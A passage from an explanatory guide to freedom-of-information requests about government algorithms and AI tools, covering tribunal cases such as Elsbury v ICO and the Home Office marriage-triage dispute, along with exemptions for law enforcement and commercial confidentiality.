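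American agencies have argued that even a simple query creates a new record. A journalist at the Center for Investigative Reporting asked the federal firearms bureau how many traced guns had once belonged to law enforcement, year by year. The bureau replied that answering would require creating a record. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled in 2020, over a dissent, that using a query to extract data an agency already holds does not create a record. The judges worried that agencies could otherwise escape the law by keeping information in databases.

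The appeals court in New York went further in 2023. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted to follow individual cases through the databases of Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The agency had removed the identity numbers that linked each person's entries, which it was entitled to do for privacy. The court held that replacing those numbers with meaningless codes would not create new records. Researchers who request a fraud model's logs need the same kind of substitution to see how one claimant's score changed over time without learning who the claimant is.

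Agencies can still refuse some requests because answering them would mean creating a new record. In a 2012 case against the CIA, a federal judge in Washington accepted that sorting a database doesn't create a new record, but held that compiling a new list or index of its contents does. Requesters should therefore ask for the entries themselves, naming the fields and dates they want, instead of a summary or catalogue.

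Officials can also make a simple query look expensive. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a civil lawsuit over MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud. The state agency proposed to display claimants' records screen by screen, print each page and scan the paper into PDFs. Opposing lawyers argued that a single database query would be enough. The court was applying the rules on evidence in lawsuits, which are stricter than FOI law, but a requester who receives a surprisingly high estimate can also ask how officials plan to extract the data.

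### What large sets of requests have returned

One refusal may reflect only one cautious official, so researchers have compared the responses to many requests. The early studies were American. In *Opening the Government's Black Boxes* (2017), Katherine Fink examined the law on disclosing algorithms and how US agencies had responded to requests for them, and concluded that both policy and practice were inconsistent.

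For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Brauneis and Goodman filed 42 requests in 23 states about six predictive programs. They chose widely used and well-reviewed programs from companies, nonprofits and partnerships with universities. They wanted to know which policy judgements each program embodied and whether it was useful and fair, but almost none of the responses gave them enough information to find out. Several agencies did not respond, and many others claimed exemptions or sent little information. Brauneis and Goodman thought more time and money would have overcome some of these barriers.

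*Whose Tweets are Surveilled for the Police* (2020) covers a smaller set of requests, sent in the summer of 2017 to ten agencies that had or once had access to DigitalStakeout, a program for monitoring social media. The researchers asked for logs of the searches that officers had run. Several departments claimed an exemption for criminal investigations, and at least two had no records to release. The one positive answer came from the police in Corvallis, Oregon, who sent spreadsheet files with links to 7,240 posts, which gave the researchers enough data for an audit.

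These studies describe agencies before ChatGPT and before most official AI registers. More recently, Sanders, Stewart and Molchanov (2024), in *Is it Just Dumb Luck?*, read the public records laws of all 50 states to find out whether they cover "smart city" technology, such as gunshot detectors and licence plate readers. They sent no requests of their own. Several states still define a "record" narrowly, and even a broad definition doesn't guarantee a complete or accurate response. Louisiana's definition covers information in electronic equipment, yet New Orleans gave incomplete and inaccurate records to journalists who asked about its surveillance cameras.

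More recent evidence comes mainly from Britain. In October 2024 Chen asked 44 public authorities how they redact documents and whether they use AI to do it. Fourteen either did not reply or cited the cost limit. Nine of ten hospital trusts answered, as did 17 of 24 universities, but only four of ten government bodies did. Of the 30 authorities that answered, 15 said they did not hold the information, and 13 of those were universities. Only one authority was using AI. It was piloting a product called Smartbox.ai, and staff checked the product's suggestions. More authorities have probably adopted such tools since.

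Currie and Spring instead studied many requests to one department, the DWP. They used WhatDoTheyKnow's labels, under which a request is successful if the department answered it without claiming any exemption.

| Period | Requests | Successful | Partly successful | Refused | Information not held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 21 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 2022–2023 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 onwards | 18 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
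| Total | 51 | 7 | 24 | 16 | 4 |

The labels are a poor measure of how much the public learned. One request labelled "successful" established only that a data-matching service was not part of a national anti-fraud scheme, while one labelled "partly successful" produced the department's 2024 fairness analysis of the advances model, the only bias audit released in seven years. The sample also leaves out requests made outside the website.

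None of this suggests that access has become much easier since the American studies. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on auditing algorithms, concludes that public bodies rarely share information about their decision-making systems despite FOI laws. It cites a biased algorithm that the UK government stopped using in immigration services in 2020 after a legal challenge without ever releasing further information about it.

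### Why requests fail

A request can fail because nobody ever made the record, because the supplier has the only copy, or because officials have it and claim an exemption. The right next step depends on the reason.

Chen attributed the many "not held" answers partly to poor record-keeping, plausibly, since an organisation with no written redaction policy has nothing to send. But the wording of the questions probably increased the number. Chen asked authorities to "describe" their process and name their biggest challenges, and an office that redacts carefully but has written none of this down can correctly reply that it doesn't hold the information. A "not held" reply to a request for "the current redaction policy" would have shown more clearly that the authority had no written policy.

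A complaint cannot produce a record that does not exist, but the absence may still be worth publishing. A council that has no report on its fraud model's error rates has apparently been sending people to investigators without knowing how often the model is wrong. The requester can also ask for the underlying figures and calculate the rates from them.

The council may also reply "not held" when the supplier wrote a report but never passed it on. Brauneis and Goodman noted that overstretched local agencies often hand data analysis to vendors, who can then make policy choices that their clients never see. A "not held" reply is therefore worth following with a request for the parts of the contract that cover testing, audit and documentation. If the supplier keeps a report on the council's behalf, the requester can argue that the council holds it. If the contract only entitles the council to ask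 for a copy, the requester can press officials to ask for one and make a new request once it arrives.

Exemptions were the main obstacle at the DWP. Of the 20 requests that produced nothing, the department refused 16 and held no information for the other four. In at least 12 of the refusals, it cited section 31 of the UK Act, which protects law enforcement, because it feared that fraudsters would use the information to avoid detection. It sometimes cited national security or commercial interests as well. Sanders and colleagues report that police and privacy exemptions are a similar obstacle in the American states. Brauneis and Goodman found that agencies also made excessive trade secrecy claims, but did not consider this the biggest obstacle, since the public can usually judge a program without its code.

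The DWP and the universities in Chen's study probably differed because a department that spends heavily on fraud detection produces many documents and has reasons to protect them, while a university may never have written a policy on redaction. Requesters can expect to argue about exemptions with a department like the DWP and to look for substitute records at a university.

An exemption is also the obstacle that persistence is most likely to overcome. The DWP refused two people who asked for the data protection assessment of its advances model, then released it to two others who had complained to the ICO. It later gave another requester a less heavily redacted version. After staff completed the model's fairness analysis in February 2024, the DWP refused two requests for it, but gave it to someone who asked that August. A refused requester should therefore check WhatDoTheyKnow before complaining,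 in case someone else has already obtained the document.

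## When an agency will not say whether it uses AI

An ordinary refusal reveals that a record exists. If revealing even that could cause harm, a public body may neither confirm nor deny that it holds any relevant records.

Refusing to confirm or deny that a record exists conceals the answer only if officials do it whether or not they hold the record. If a police force answered "no" when it had no contract with a facial recognition company, but refused to confirm or deny when it had one, requesters would soon read every refusal as a yes. Forces therefore have reason to refuse in both cases, and a journalist cannot report a refusal as an admission.

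### The exemptions behind the reply

Most exemptions in the UK Act can remove an authority's duty to say whether it holds information, as well as its duty to provide it. The authority generally has to show that confirming or denying would itself cause the harm the exemption is meant to prevent, which is usually harder than showing that releasing the documents would.

| Exemption | What it protects | What the body must establish |
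|---|---|---|
| UK Act, section 31 | Law enforcement, including crime prevention, tax collection and immigration control | Actual or likely harm, and that the public interest favours secrecy |
| UK Act, section 23 | Information from or about listed security bodies, such as MI5 and GCHQ | The connection with such a body; there is no public interest test |
| UK Act, section 24 | National security more widely | That secrecy is reasonably necessary for national security, and that the public interest favours it |
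| US Act, Exemption 7(E) | Techniques, procedures and guidelines in law enforcement records | For guidelines, a risk that disclosure would help people get round the law; courts disagree on whether techniques need the same proof |
| US Act, Exemption 1 | Classified information on national defence or foreign policy | That officials classified it properly under an executive order |

Section 31 is the usual obstacle for requests about benefits, tax and immigration software. Section 23 matters less often but is much harder to overcome. The UK Act does not cover MI5 or GCHQ, so section 23 comes up when a requester asks another body, such as the Home Office, about a tool that MI5 or GCHQ may have supplied. Authorities often cite sections 23 and 24 together so that their choice of section does not reveal whether an intelligence agency is involved. A minister can also certify that the exemption applies,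 and the requester can challenge that certificate only before a tribunal.

In the United States, the reply is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. A journalist asked for records of the agency's efforts to suppress the story, and in 1976 a federal appeals court accepted that an agency could refuse to say whether such records existed, provided it justified the refusal under one of the Act's exemptions. Exemption 1 is the natural choice for military and intelligence systems, and could also cover some government tests of frontier models. Exemption 7(E) applies only to records compiled for law enforcement, so it would not cover records about a chatbot that answers questions about pensions.

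Official statements are the best evidence against a Glomar response. The American Civil Liberties Union asked the CIA for records on drone strikes, and in 2013 the appeals court in Washington rejected the agency's refusal to confirm that it had any, because senior officials had already spoken publicly about the strikes. The CIA then acknowledged having records but withheld them, and in 2016 the same court ruled for the agency because the contents were classified. It therefore helps a person asking about an AI tool to quote any speech, contract notice or register entry in which the government has acknowledged it, though the agency is likely to argue next that it can withhold the contents.

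### Elsbury v Information Commissioner

Thomas Elsbury, a tax adviser whose business helps companies claim tax relief on research and development (R&D), suspected that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, was using AI to help write its letters. Companies and other advisers had shown him letters with American spellings and em dashes, and some that did not fit the facts of the claim, according to the First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025). He also worried about confidentiality, because staff might be pasting R&D claims into a public chatbot, and those claims describe inventions that competitors would like to know about.

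In December 2023 Elsbury asked HMRC how its R&D compliance team used large language models such as ChatGPT. His request had six parts, covering the purposes, the choice of models, data protection, any studies of the results, staff policies and future plans.

HMRC replied in January 2024 that it held the information but would withhold it under section 31, because disclosure would harm tax collection. It repeated this in May after an internal review. By then Elsbury had complained to the ICO, and in September HMRC told the ICO that both replies had been wrong and that it should have refused to confirm or deny that it held the information.

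The regulator, the ICO, accepted HMRC's new position in its *Decision notice* (2024). It reasoned that either answer would help fraudsters. If HMRC confirmed that it held the information, fraudsters would look for ways to avoid detection, and if HMRC denied it, they would conclude that they did not need to. The ICO called the ambiguity "a powerful deterrent". HMRC had published general material about exploring AI, but the ICO did not think this undermined the refusal, because Elsbury had asked about one team.

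A narrow request takes less work to answer, but it also makes it easier for officials to argue that answering yes or no would expose an operation. Requesters can separately ask for the department's general rules on staff use of chatbots, because confirming that such rules exist would reveal almost nothing about any particular team.

Elsbury appealed. The tribunal applied the usual three-part test for prejudice, but to the harm from confirming or denying, since the contents were not yet in dispute:

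1. Everyone agreed that the interest at stake was tax collection.
2. On whether a yes or no could cause real harm, Elsbury argued that HMRC had described only a theoretical risk. The panel agreed with him that nobody had shown a causal link, and put its detailed reasons in a confidential annex.
3. On likelihood, the ICO had accepted that harm was more probable than not, whereas the panel found the risk of increased fraud "unsubstantiated and unevidenced".

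The panel also thought it was too late for HMRC to change its reply. HMRC had twice said that it held the information, and withdrawing that confirmation was "like trying to force the genie back in its bottle". Authorities do sometimes succeed in changing their grounds for refusal. The DWP first relied on section 31 to withhold information about its fraud model for Universal Credit advances, then switched to the cost limit during the investigation. The regulator, the ICO, accepted the switch in *Department for Work and Pensions* (2023). But unlike HMRC's change, a claim that a search would cost too much does not depend on people forgetting an earlier answer.

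The panel also weighed the public interest, in case it was wrong about the law. R&D claims had fallen from 80,000 to 90,000 a year to 66,000, and Elsbury said some small companies were repaying relief of £5,000 to £10,000 to avoid a dispute with HMRC. The panel found it plausible that distrust had discouraged honest companies as much as enforcement had deterred fraudulent ones. HMRC's silence made the distrust worse by reinforcing the belief that its staff were using AI, perhaps without permission.

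The First-tier Tribunal heard only Elsbury's side in person, because the ICO did not attend and HMRC was not a party. Nobody challenged his evidence, so the panel's finding that the letters "indicate" the use of AI rests on his account of their style and errors. Those features may have other explanations, since a spellchecker can introduce American spellings and officials sent irrelevant letters long before ChatGPT existed. The decision is better evidence of how an unsupported refusal can fail than of whether HMRC uses AI to write its letters. First-tier decisions do not bind later panels, but requesters can cite them.

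### What HMRC had to do, and what it answered

The tribunal gave HMRC 35 working days to say, for each part of the request, whether it had held the information. HMRC also had to supply any information it had held or issue a refusal notice giving its grounds. It could have complied by confirming that it held a policy and then refusing to release it.

Many reports described a broader order. Craggs (2025) wrote in *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* that HMRC had to disclose whether and when it had used AI to reject claims. The accountancy firm Azets gave a similar account in *HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used in assessing R&D*, but added that the ruling did not confirm any use of AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons set out the choice between supplying the information and refusing it. The distinction matters because HMRC could hold information about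 AI without using AI. For example, a memo that forbids staff to use ChatGPT would fall within Elsbury's request for policies.

Shirley (2025), in *AI in HMRC*, went furthest, stating that the tribunal had "revealed" HMRC's use of AI to assess and reject claims. The tribunal made no such finding. Shirley later explained on the same page that AI had written the opening paragraphs, including this statement, but he then asserted in his own words that HMRC was using AI to produce correspondence.

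HMRC's eventual answer was close to a denial. *HMRC's plans for AI* (Cattell, 2025), an article for the accountancy body ICAS, relays a report by the *Financial Times*, which saw the reply. HMRC said that the R&D compliance team did not use generative AI in its work on claims, and that the technology "was not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters". The newspaper also reported suggestions that individual caseworkers might have used it without authorisation. Azets noted that HMRC had included the team in its plans for AI but had given no details of how it limited informal use.

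These accounts are compatible. HMRC probably had no approved tool for writing the letters, but a caseworker could still have used a chatbot on a personal account and left no record in HMRC's files. Elsbury's request could establish whether there was an official system, but it could not rule out unofficial use. In a follow-up request, a requester could ask for the guidance given to caseworkers, any investigations of unauthorised use, and the number of visits to chatbot websites from the team's computers, if HMRC logs them.

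The answer also weakens the case for the original secrecy. HMRC eventually gave the kind of denial that the ICO had expected to encourage fraud. But a company with a false R&D claim gains little from learning that a person wrote its letter. This is because the request was mostly about how staff handled claims and correspondence, and a drafting tool need not help choose whom to investigate. Requests about detection are a harder case. In *HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC)* (2026), issued almost a year after the Elsbury ruling, the ICO again allowed HMRC to withhold information about R&D claims under section 31, this time after HMRC had confirmed that it held some.

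### Whether disclosure helps people evade detection

The answer depends on what officials disclose. In the earlier invented example, the council investigates housing benefit claims that score above 70. Suppose a dishonest claimant would score 76, including 8 points for a recent change of address.

If the claimant learns only that the model exists, he knows that someone may check his claim, which might deter him. If he also learns that changes of address count, he may try to hide his move, without knowing whether that will be enough. Once he knows the points and the threshold, he can calculate that hiding the move would lower his score to 68 and avoid an investigation. Even then, the council might learn of the move from tax records. If the 8 points had been for his age, he could not have avoided them.

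British departments have often admitted that a detection tool exists. The Home Office confirmed to the Public Law Project, a charity, in less than three weeks that it used a "triage model" to decide which proposed marriages to investigate as shams. Couples who fail triage must wait longer to marry while officials investigate. The charity asked for the model's criteria but deliberately left out their weightings. The Home Office withheld most of the criteria under section 31, and the dispute reached the First-tier Tribunal in *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023).

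The charity had good reason to ask, because a Home Office graph showed that between 20 and 25 percent of couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner failed triage, compared with around 10 percent of those with an Indian partner. Nationality was not one of the criteria. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, gave evidence that a list of inputs would help to show whether any of them acted as a proxy for nationality, and whether the Home Office could justify using it. The list would help even without the weights. The law professor Joseph Tomlinson added that people cannot manipulate fixed traits, and that evading a model effectively usually requires knowing how it combines its inputs.

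The tribunal still upheld the refusal. It reasoned that people who knew the criteria would predictably change their behaviour or their answers to investigators, and it called the Home Office "best placed" to judge the harm. It accepted that the model caused some indirect discrimination but doubted that the criteria would help anyone understand that discrimination, and it did not explain why Binns was wrong. It also pointed to other remedies, such as judicial review and the right under data protection law to an explanation of automated decisions.

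The criteria the Home Office released weaken its argument. According to the Upper Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024), the model had eight criteria. The released ones included the couple's age difference, the registrar's observations of their behaviour, and the number of flights they had taken together. The Home Office disclosed the age criterion because age is a protected characteristic, and judged that the public interest in understanding any discrimination outweighed the risk. But couples could prepare for the other two by booking flights together or rehearsing for a meeting with the registrar. If officials could safely publish those criteria, they needed a specific reason for withholding each of the others. They may have given such reasons in the confidential evidence. The Upper Tribunal, which considers only errors of law, dismissed the charity's appeal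 on every ground, so the refusal stood.

Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action, as Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* explains. The campaign group obtained some information about it after a year of requests and a complaint to the ICO. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* reports that the Home Office had refused to give specifics, saying migrants would use them to "game" the system. The ICO upheld redactions to documents about the tool, under the part of section 31 that protects immigration control.

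The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has also succeeded in withholding some information about its machine-learning models for Universal Credit fraud. In *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024), the Information Commissioner's Office allowed this after the department had released the rest. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the department has also redacted parts of its fairness analysis to stop people from gaming the system.

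In April 2022, Jake Hurfurt asked the UK Department for Work and Pensions for the data protection assessments of AI in its risk and intelligence service. The department refused, then released redacted copies during the Information Commissioner's Office's investigation and more material during the tribunal hearing. It defended the remaining redactions by citing two cases of organised benefit fraud. One gang had used stolen identities, and the other had obtained £53.9 million by submitting false documents and trying again whenever the department rejected a claim. The First-tier Tribunal noted in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) that nothing suggested either gang had used knowledge of how the department processed data.

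The panel nevertheless dismissed the appeal. It relied on what it called common sense, comparing fraudsters to a thief who steals where there are no security cameras. Unlike the panel in the marriage case, it gave the department's opinion no significant weight. It examined the withheld material by type and found a risk in almost all of it, including details of data sharing and the dates of assessments when read alongside their subjects. It also doubted that the public would learn much about bias from the redacted passages, since most did not concern AI or automated decisions.

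Much of the First-tier Tribunal's reasoning depends on the "mosaic effect", in which individually harmless details become useful to criminals when combined. Currie and Spring assembled their account of DWP fraud models by combining details in this way, so the effect is real. But the department keeps no register of what it has released under FOI law, so officials will find it hard to know what another detail would add.

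Total fraud figures are a poor measure of the harm from disclosure. The DWP lost an estimated £8.3 billion to fraud and error in the year to 2023, but the harm from releasing a particular document is only the loss it would add. The department's top official told MPs that its model for Universal Credit advances had directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected (Civil Service World, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). If everyone the model now catches learned to avoid it, the direct loss would be under £1.7 million a year. The loss could be larger if organised gangs used the knowledge to submit many more false claims, or if the model currently deters people from trying.

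The DWP could test whether disclosure helps people evade its model. Its caseworkers already review a random sample of advance claims that the model did not rate as high risk. If the department published one of the model's inputs and fraud in that sample then rose, people might be learning to avoid the model. The department would have to rule out other causes, such as a general rise in fraud, but even a rough result would be better evidence than an analogy with security cameras. None of the published tribunal reasons cites such a test.

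### The secret risk model in SyRI

The Dutch government kept secret the risk model and indicators used in SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a system for finding possible welfare and tax fraud. It argued that people who knew them might change their behaviour to avoid detection. SyRI could combine 17 categories of data, including work, benefits, housing and debts, and officials used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers took the state to court.

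In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled in a human rights case, not an FOI appeal, that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the secrecy counted against the government. The two sides disagreed about whether SyRI used self-learning methods or simply compared data, and the state had not given the court enough information to check. The law also did not require officials to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so they could not easily contest it.

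In the British cases, the tribunals read the withheld material in private and then decided whether the public could have it. The Dutch court instead had to decide whether the state could justify using SyRI at all. Without verifiable information about the model, it found the safeguards inadequate. The government did not appeal and stopped using the system. The court never ordered it to publish the risk model, so the claimants got the system stopped without learning how it had scored people.

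## When a supplier claims commercial confidentiality

In the SyRI case, the Dutch state was protecting its own risk model. When a company has supplied the system, officials often refuse requests on the grounds that disclosure would damage the company's business. How well this argument works depends heavily on the country. A US agency can withhold much of what a supplier keeps private, while a British authority usually has to show that release would harm someone and then weigh that harm against the public interest.

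### The legal tests

| Law | Information covered | Harm the body must show | Public interest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Act, Exemption 4, before 2019 | Trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information | None for trade secrets; for other information, usually substantial harm to the supplier's competitive position | No |
| US Act, Exemption 4, since 2019 | Trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that its owner keeps private | Foreseeable harm, under a separate rule of 2016 that courts interpret differently | No |
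| UK Act, section 43(1) | Trade secrets | None beyond meeting the definition | Yes |
| UK Act, section 43(2) | Any information | Actual or likely harm to someone's commercial interests | Yes |
| UK Act, section 41 | Information that someone else gave the authority in confidence | That release would be a breach of confidence | Only as a defence to a claim for breach of confidence |
| Dutch Woo, Article 5.1(1)(c) | Company and manufacturing data that a business gave the government in confidence | None | No |
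| Dutch Woo, Article 5.1(2)(f) | Other competitively sensitive company data | Harm to the company's competitive interests | Yes |
| US state laws | Trade secrets, and in some states other business information | Varies | Varies |

Most American disputes are about what "confidential" means. From 1974, federal courts generally treated commercial information as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause the company "substantial" competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, relied on that test when it asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. After a two-day trial, a judge found that disclosure could harm the shops, but not substantially, and ordered the department to release the figures.

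In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court reversed that result and abolished the test. Information now counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The justices left open whether the assurance is essential. A supplier that posts its prices online has not kept them private, whatever label it puts on the contract. Spivack (2026), in *How private companies reaping taxpayer largesse use trade secrets*, therefore overstates the new test in describing it as allowing companies simply to label information "confidential".

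The foreseeable harm rule of 2016, as quoted in FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, separately requires harm to an interest that the exemption protects. The Supreme Court did not discuss this rule because the newspaper's request was older than it.

*Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (Varadarajan, 2024) describes how lower courts then disagreed about which interest Exemption 4 protects. A California court held that it protects confidentiality itself. On that view, any release causes harm and the 2016 rule adds nothing. A court in Washington required genuine harm to the supplier's business. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York also required commercial or financial harm, though the harm need not be "substantial". No other appeals court had settled the question by early 2024.

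Suppliers can still win under the stricter reading. In the New York case, the court upheld redactions to a drug company's clinical study reports because the government had explained in reasonable detail how disclosure would hurt the company. The court added that the US Act has no exception for disclosures that would serve public health. In August 2026, a district court also found foreseeable competitive harm in a dispute over documents that Tyson Foods had submitted to support a "climate-friendly" beef label, according to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026). One of those documents set out an accounting methodology, which is perhaps the closest of these examples to a risk model's design documents.

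Requesters have had more success arguing that information is not "commercial". The Bureau of Prisons refused to name the companies that supplied a drug for executions, fearing that bad publicity would lose them business. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington held that, to count as commercial, information must itself concern trade or profit. It found that the bureau had not shown this for the names, and that possible public disapproval of a supplier was not enough.

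In Britain a trade secret can be business information, such as a customer list, whereas under Exemption 4 courts have typically required something technical. The ICO says the information must be secret, valuable because it is secret, and protected by reasonable steps. Even then, the authority must apply the public interest test. Most claims rely instead on section 43(2), which covers any information but requires evidence of harm.

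Section 41 is an absolute exemption, but it covers only information that the authority obtained from someone else, as the ICO's *Information provided in confidence (section 41)* (2017) explains. Tribunals have generally held that a signed contract fails this test, because both sides agreed its terms and neither gave them to the other. An annex describing technology that the supplier had already developed may pass. The law of confidence also has a public interest defence, so officials must still consider the case for disclosure.

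The Dutch Woo gives absolute protection to company and manufacturing data that a business shared in confidence. Courts have read this category narrowly. To qualify, data must reveal something about the company's technical operations, production, sales, customers or suppliers, which usually excludes purely financial figures. For other competitively sensitive data, the public body must weigh the company's interest against disclosure.

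Every US state has some kind of trade secret exemption, according to Spivack. Many use the definition in the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law, which requires information to have economic value because others do not know it. New York also protects other information that companies submit, but only if its release would substantially injure their competitive position. The New York police are therefore still subject to much the same test that the Supreme Court rejected for federal agencies.

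### How a claim proceeds

A British authority that expects to withhold information to protect a supplier's commercial interests must normally ask the supplier for its views within the 20 working days allowed for the request. When someone asked Derry City Council for its agreement with Ryanair, the council argued that disclosure would harm the airline, though it had not consulted Ryanair. The tribunal could imagine why an airline might object, but it refused to speculate without evidence from Ryanair.

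A supplier cannot veto disclosure. If it objects, the authority still has to decide whether the objection is sound, and if it has no concerns, the authority should not invent any for it. A requester who has been refused can ask whether the authority consulted the supplier, when, and which passages the supplier objected to. If the supplier objected only to disclosing its day rates, a refusal to release the whole contract will be difficult to defend.

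General statements about competition are also not enough. In a 2018 case involving Hartlepool council, the tribunal gave the example of a widget maker, who could not rely on saying that widgets are a competitive business but might succeed by showing that the document reveals an efficient method its rivals do not know. In *London Borough of Hillingdon v The Information Commissioner*, a First-tier Tribunal case, the regulator said the council had not explained how releasing the specific contract information would harm it. Local Government Lawyer reported that, in an older dispute over a health service network contract with BT, the tribunal said it expected the Department of Health to work through the government's own disclosure guidelines in future and explain any departure from them.

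British suppliers cannot appeal to the regulator against a decision to release information, but they can ask a court to prevent a breach of confidence. In the Netherlands, the deadline for answering a request pauses while the public body waits for the company's views. If the body expects the company to object to a release, it must wait two weeks before handing over the records, which gives the company time to seek a court order.

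American suppliers have stronger procedural rights. Under a presidential order of 1987, federal agencies notify companies before releasing information that may be confidential and let them object. If the agency still intends to release it, the company can file a "reverse FOIA" lawsuit to stop it. Companies may also join a case that the requester has brought. In the *Argus Leader* dispute, the Department of Agriculture lost at trial and decided not to appeal, but it alerted the shops, and their trade association took the case to the Supreme Court and won.

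In state cases, a supplier's objection can force a requester into a long court fight. Jobs to Move America, a labour group, sought records on whether the bus manufacturer New Flyer was keeping its promises about jobs in a $500 million contract with Los Angeles County's transport authority. The authority planned to release the records, but New Flyer sued and the authority did not oppose the suit. The group spent more than 18 months in court before it obtained many of the documents. The documents showed that New Flyer had paid many workers no more than $17 an hour early in the contract, though it had promised jobs paying up to nearly $50. New Flyer later settled a fraud complaint for $7 million without admitting wrongdoing.

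A similar request about Kawasaki's subway cars for New York has been less successful. The transport authority there refused it in 2023, citing trade secrets among other reasons. Spivack reported in October 2026 that a judge had taken no action on the case since hearing arguments 27 months earlier.

### One contract, line by line

Suppose the council in the earlier example pays its supplier £240,000 over three years: £50,000 a year for a licence and £900 a day for 100 days of a data scientist's time. The contract also lists the model's inputs, and in an annex the supplier reports that 40 of every 100 claims flagged in its tests were fraudulent. The council later ran a pilot and found that only 25 of every 100 flagged claims were.

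The table gives estimates of whether a US federal agency, a Dutch municipality and a city in New York State could withhold each item on commercial grounds if all three had signed the same contract and run similar pilots.

| Item | US Exemption 4 | UK sections 43 and 41 | Dutch Woo | New York law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Total price | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
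| Licence fee and day rate | Likely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Supplier's test results | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Results of the buyer's pilot | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Input variables | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Source code | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |

Governments routinely publish the names of companies that win contracts, so a supplier's name is usually not a secret. Companies that supplied an execution drug could not rely on the risk of hostile publicity to keep their names confidential, so a seller of fraud-detection software will find it hard to do so.

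The breakdown of the price is more sensitive than the total. A rival who knows the £900 day rate can offer £850, but the £240,000 total does not show how the supplier reached it. Bids are highly sensitive during a competition but may become less so after the council awards the contract. The council can argue that disclosure would weaken its position in the next competition, but it has to show that another competition is likely reasonably soon and that the two purchases are similar. The National Maritime Museum lost on this point when it refused to reveal what it had paid an artist. It was about to negotiate with another artist, but the two artists' work was too different for the price to be much of a guide.

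British decisions on prices have gone both ways. In the ICO's *NHS England* (2026), the regulator ordered the health service to disclose prices in invoices from Palantir, an American data analysis company, rejecting the use of sections 41 and 43. NHS England could withhold only the layout of the invoices, under the law enforcement exemption, presumably because fraudsters might copy it. But the BBC was allowed to withhold what it had paid a research agency for a report on diversity (Wilkins, 2023, *Information Appeals Commissioner determines that BBC did not have to disclose*).

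Whether information can be withheld depends partly on who produced it. The supplier's error rate came from its own tests, so it could fall under section 41, Exemption 4 or the absolute Dutch ground if the supplier had kept it private. Section 41 does not cover the pilot error rate, because the council measured it itself rather than obtaining it from someone else. Exemption 4 likewise does not cover information that the federal government created, but it still protects a supplier's data that officials have copied into their own report.

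The supplier might say that the pilot result would drive away customers. In Britain this could count as commercial harm, but the public has a strong interest in knowing that three quarters of flagged claimants had done nothing fraudulent. American agencies do not weigh that interest, so the requester would have to argue that the result is not commercial information. One federal court has held that consumers' complaints about the effects of Juul e-cigarettes were not commercial information. The legal scholar Camilla Hrdy, whom Varadarajan cites, similarly argues that merely embarrassing information lacks the economic value a trade secret must have.

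The widget example is a good guide for input variables. Any competitor could guess that a benefit fraud model uses changes of address, so revealing this would tell them little. A supplier would have a better claim if it had discovered an unusual predictor after years of research. The council should then withhold that predictor and release the rest. Officials are more likely to withhold the whole list, arguing that releasing it would help fraudsters.

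Source code is the easiest item to defend as a trade secret, because a competitor could copy it directly. Whether the council holds the code and who owns the intellectual property in it are separate questions.

### What disputes have released

In November 2023, NHS England awarded a consortium led by Palantir the contract for the Federated Data Platform, which connects health data across the NHS. It published the contract just before Christmas with 417 of its 586 pages, or 71 percent, blank. A privacy technology contract with the company IQVIA had three quarters of its pages fully redacted, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to republish Palantir patient data contract with fewer redactions* (2024). Good Law Project, a campaign group, threatened legal action.

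Good Law Project's *NHS signed Palantir contract then carried on negotiating* reports that NHS England's lawyers said the blank pages, which included terms on data protection, were still "subject to commercial negotiation". The redactions therefore concealed, at least in part, that the parties had not finished agreeing the contract. NHS England said that it had complied with procurement regulations. Good Law Project's *A win in the fight for transparency over Palantir’s NHS data contract* (2024) reports that NHS England had republished both contracts by late March 2024 with fewer redactions, including in key sections on the protection of personal data.

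When commercial arguments for withholding information are weak, officials may have others. In ICO's *Department of Health & Social Care (DHSC)* (2026), the regulator allowed the health department to withhold information about the same platform because it concerned the development of government policy. Good Law Project's *We’re in court to make ministers come clean on Palantir* (2026) describes a High Court challenge to the department's refusal, on the same grounds, to release ministers' briefings. The group argues that software already running in hospitals is not a future policy. Two weeks after that account was published, the government announced that Palantir's contract would end in March 2029, according to Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026).

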